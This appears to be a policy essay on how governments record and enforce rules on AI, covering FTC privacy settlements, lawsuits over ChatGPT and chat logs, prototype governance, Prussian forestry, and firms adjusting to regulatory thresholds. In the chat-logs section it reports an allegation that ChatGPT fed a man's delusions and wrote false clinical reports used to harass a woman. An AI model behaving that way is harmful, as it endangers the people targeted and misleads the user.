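The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. NBC News had reported in 2019 that the company was using customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned on a feature. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default and that users could not turn it off. It also alleged that the company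 had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them.

Everalbum neither admitted nor denied this. The order required it to delete the photos and the algorithms and models it had developed from improperly obtained photos, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*. The FTC did not need a list of facial recognition systems to act, because it could compare what the company did with what it had promised its customers.

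A later case shows how slow this method can be. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, although its privacy policy ruled out such sharing. The FTC began investigating after a New York Times article in 2019 and announced a settlement on 30 March 2026. The settlement bars OkCupid and its parent company for 20 years from misrepresenting how they handle data. It imposes no fine, because the FTC has no authority to issue one for this type of violation, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai says it has deleted the photos and the models it trained on them. The settlement did not require this, as Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech* reports.

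Incident databases were no faster to record the case. The OECD's monitor dates its entry, *OkCupid Settles FTC Case Over Unauthorized Sharing of User Photos* (2026), to the day of the settlement, so a researcher who counted incidents by entry date would place it twelve years after OkCupid shared the photos.

A case about deception also needs a false or misleading statement. A company that promised nothing about its users' photos would be harder to accuse, even if it did the same thing with them. The FTC's interest in deleting models also seems to be fading under new officials, although the law has not changed. In January 2024, the law firm Mintz (2024) quoted an FTC official who called it a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures",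 according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*.

### Chat logs in court

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. According to her complaint, the chatbot fed his delusions and produced false clinical reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She also alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system flagged and deactivated his account in August 2025, and that a member of staff reviewed and restored it the next day. OpenAI said that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation.

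Five days after that suspension, a judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a further hearing and to give the woman's lawyers the man's chat logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that her lawyer contrasted the court's speed with the company's months of inaction. The court could act quickly because the woman knew who was harassing her and which product he was using. OpenAI's records could then help show what had happened.

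Other families are suing OpenAI over deaths and psychological harm, mainly for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined 12 of these cases in February, and by December there were 33. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the court agrees, the families could not use strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that one family went three months without information while police examined their son's devices. Their lawsuit relies heavily on his messages with the chatbot.

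Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the complaints draw on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack. Iowa added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Published incident reports can therefore help enforcement, but using them in lawsuits also gives companies a reason to publish less, much as the threat of fines once made pilots wary of reporting their mistakes.

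Lawsuits work best when people know they have been harmed and suspect AI was involved. They would not help a job applicant who never learned that a secret score had ruled them out. They also usually come after the harm, which is a serious limitation if the harm is a catastrophe.

These cases are evidence that governments can enforce some rules on AI before they have built AI records. Hadfield notes that when she wrote, ordinary business registration was almost the only kind that applied to American AI developers, and it was enough for people to sue them. But regulators and courts still relied on records that existed before anyone complained, such as company registers, privacy policies and chat logs. Enforcement was also patchy, because it depended on a visible harm, a known company, and a journalist, victim or official who decided to pursue the case.

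### Governing by prototype

Johns (2019) argues in *From Planning to Prototypes* that making a society legible is no longer "a precondition for action" by states. She contrasts Indonesia's national planning agency with Pulse Lab Jakarta, a short walk away, which the agency founded with the United Nations in 2012. The planning agency represents the older approach of maps, censuses and national plans. The lab looks for patterns in large collections of digital data and tests rough versions of policies, as a start-up might release an unfinished product to see how customers use it.

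She isn't recommending this. She is concerned that critics' decades of attacks on planners for ignoring local knowledge have much less force against officials who constantly experiment and adjust.

Some AI governance fits her description. Italy's ban worked rather like a prototype, since the Garante issued a blunt order and OpenAI changed its product within weeks. The OECD's software finds incidents in a stream of news, so nobody has to file a report. OpenAI's safety system flagged the alleged stalker's account based on what he typed, months before his former girlfriend sued.

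But officials need older kinds of record when they have to compel someone to act. Italy's fine failed because of where a company had its office. The automated flag led to no lasting action until the woman complained and sued. Companies own most of the useful data about AI, such as chat logs and training logs. A government that wants to search that data has to know which company to ask and have the legal power to demand access.

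Even the Jakarta lab's approach relied on planning. In 2010 Robert Kirkpatrick, who directed its parent organisation, described how the approach might work in a food crisis. Software would detect rising food prices and more people asking about the cost of fertiliser. The national government would then send a team to assess households in the affected region, and existing aid programmes would supply vouchers and school meals. The response to this early warning would rely on institutions that already knew where people lived.

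In *Tech-based Prototypes in Climate Governance*, Leiter and Petersmann (2022) found a related limit in a British competition for climate technology. A prototype had to be replicable and work on a larger scale to be useful beyond its first trial. These requirements bring back the standard measures that prototyping was supposed to avoid.

Johns is probably right that governments can *act* without legibility in Scott's sense. Enforcement is more demanding, because officials must prove a breach by a particular person or company and impose a consequence that survives a court challenge.

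### The forest and the table

In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber their forests would yield. In Scott's account, they sorted trees into size classes, worked out how much wood a standard tree of each size contained, and multiplied by the number of trees. Their tables left out nearly everything else in the forest, including the plants that villagers used for food, fodder and medicine.

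Then they changed the forest to match the tables. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) retells it, they cleared the mixed woodland and planted Norway spruce, which produced the most timber, in an evenly spaced grid. A forester could then estimate the whole forest's yield from a small sample.

The first generation of trees grew very well, partly because the old forest had left rich soil behind, but the second did much worse. Scott cites an estimate that timber production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Planting trees of the same age and species also made the forest more vulnerable to storms and insects. Foresters later put up boxes for the birds that had once nested in hollow trees.

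Replanting the forest to suit the count did the damage, rather than the counting itself, though landowners who wanted timber might have planted spruce anyway. AI records could do similar harm, by leaving things out or by changing what they measure.

A register with a compute threshold excludes small models, including dangerous ones, and an incident database excludes harms that nobody reports. Most of these records also leave out the people affected. In Hadfield's register, the entry for a model like Clarifai's would give the source of the photos but not name the three million people in them. The federal inventory described the Hurricane Score but did not list anyone it had scored.

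Any usable record will have such omissions, and a list of everyone affected would create privacy problems. The omissions become harmful if officials start treating the record as if it covered all of AI. New York's small office will spend most of its time on the few companies that file with it, and could easily give less attention to a dangerous model from a company outside the register.

### Do developers adjust to thresholds?

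Chip designers have adjusted their products to stay within regulatory limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second, which Nvidia's A100 matched exactly. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a later Nvidia chip slowed in a similar way. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-exchange limit and tightened its rules on computing power.

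Some federal agencies also adjusted, by dropping the high-impact label from certain AI uses. Companies can adjust by choosing where to locate. ADVANT Nctm advises AI companies that the country they choose for their European office, and how quickly its regulator recognises that office, is a "strategic lever" for managing legal risk. Other companies can now see the advantage of moving quickly, though this advice doesn't show why OpenAI chose Ireland.

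It is harder to tell whether developers limit their training runs for legal reasons. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations might have been avoiding New York's law or might have run out of money. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could get better results by putting more compute into the later stages of training, a reason unrelated to legal thresholds.

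A register of training runs could help show whether developers adjust their runs to stay under the threshold of 10^26 operations, if it included runs somewhat below that size. If they did, too many runs would end just under the threshold, just as a poor-quality census records too many people as exactly 40 or 45 years old. With only a few dozen runs of that size, though, the pattern might take years to become clear.

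The Nvidia example suggests that officials should expect companies to adjust to a threshold and should be able to change it quickly. Not every adjustment is bad, since a developer that trains a smaller model to avoid paperwork may also be building a less dangerous one. Adjustment is a problem when it gets a model under the threshold without making it less dangerous.

### What a register could cost

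The Trump administration has objected most prominently to the burden of AI regulation. Its AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past orders and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The FTC then set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate customer reviews. Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner, had argued that the agency needed proof of harm and should not ban a useful product because somebody might misuse it.

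Hadfield replies that a register should require as little information as possible, and that a well-run company should already know what it is building and how it has tested it. This is convincing for large developers and for short forms like New York's, but less so for detailed entries on every version of a model. Holyoak's argument is also mainly about banning products, and in one respect it supports keeping records, because regulators who must prove harm rather than speculate about it need someone to have recorded that harm.

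Privacy concerns both people who worry about governments and companies that hold users' data. In 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its promises to users. In the stalking case, the same logs could help protect a woman and reveal a great deal about a man's mental illness.

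A register of developers or models doesn't need any information about users, so the objection doesn't apply to New York's portal or to most of Hadfield's proposal. It still applies to records that link agents to their users, and to rules that make data centres investigate their customers. In both cases, there need to be limits on who can search the data and how long anyone may keep it. The Down Survey shows that a government can use an accurate record to take things from the people in it.

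AI companies also worry that rivals or hostile governments could learn their secrets from a register. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for a similar reason. Hadfield proposes keeping the entries confidential to the government. But intruders can get into government systems, as the Medicare breach showed, and an office that held every leading developer's training methods would be an obvious target. Collecting less would be safer. For example, developers could file basic facts and keep the sensitive documents themselves until an official asks for them. The EU already does much of this, but officials then depend more on companies to keep their documents accurate.

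The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI executives who call for regulation stand to gain from a government-protected cartel that keeps out start-ups and open-source competitors. Hadfield's own account of the history of registration gives this argument some support. Medieval guilds and chartered companies registered their members partly to control who could enter a trade, and the members shared the profits with the ruler.

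A start-up would only have to describe its model to join Hadfield's proposed register, though, and company-based rules like New York's can exempt firms with little revenue. These replies work as long as the register stays a list. But Hadfield hopes it will be the "seed crystal" for future regulatory agencies, and her proposal lets officials suspend an entry. If officials began to require approval before a model could be sold, the large companies already on the register would probably help write the conditions. They could gain by making those conditions expensive to meet, as French landowners could gain by valuing their own fields too low.
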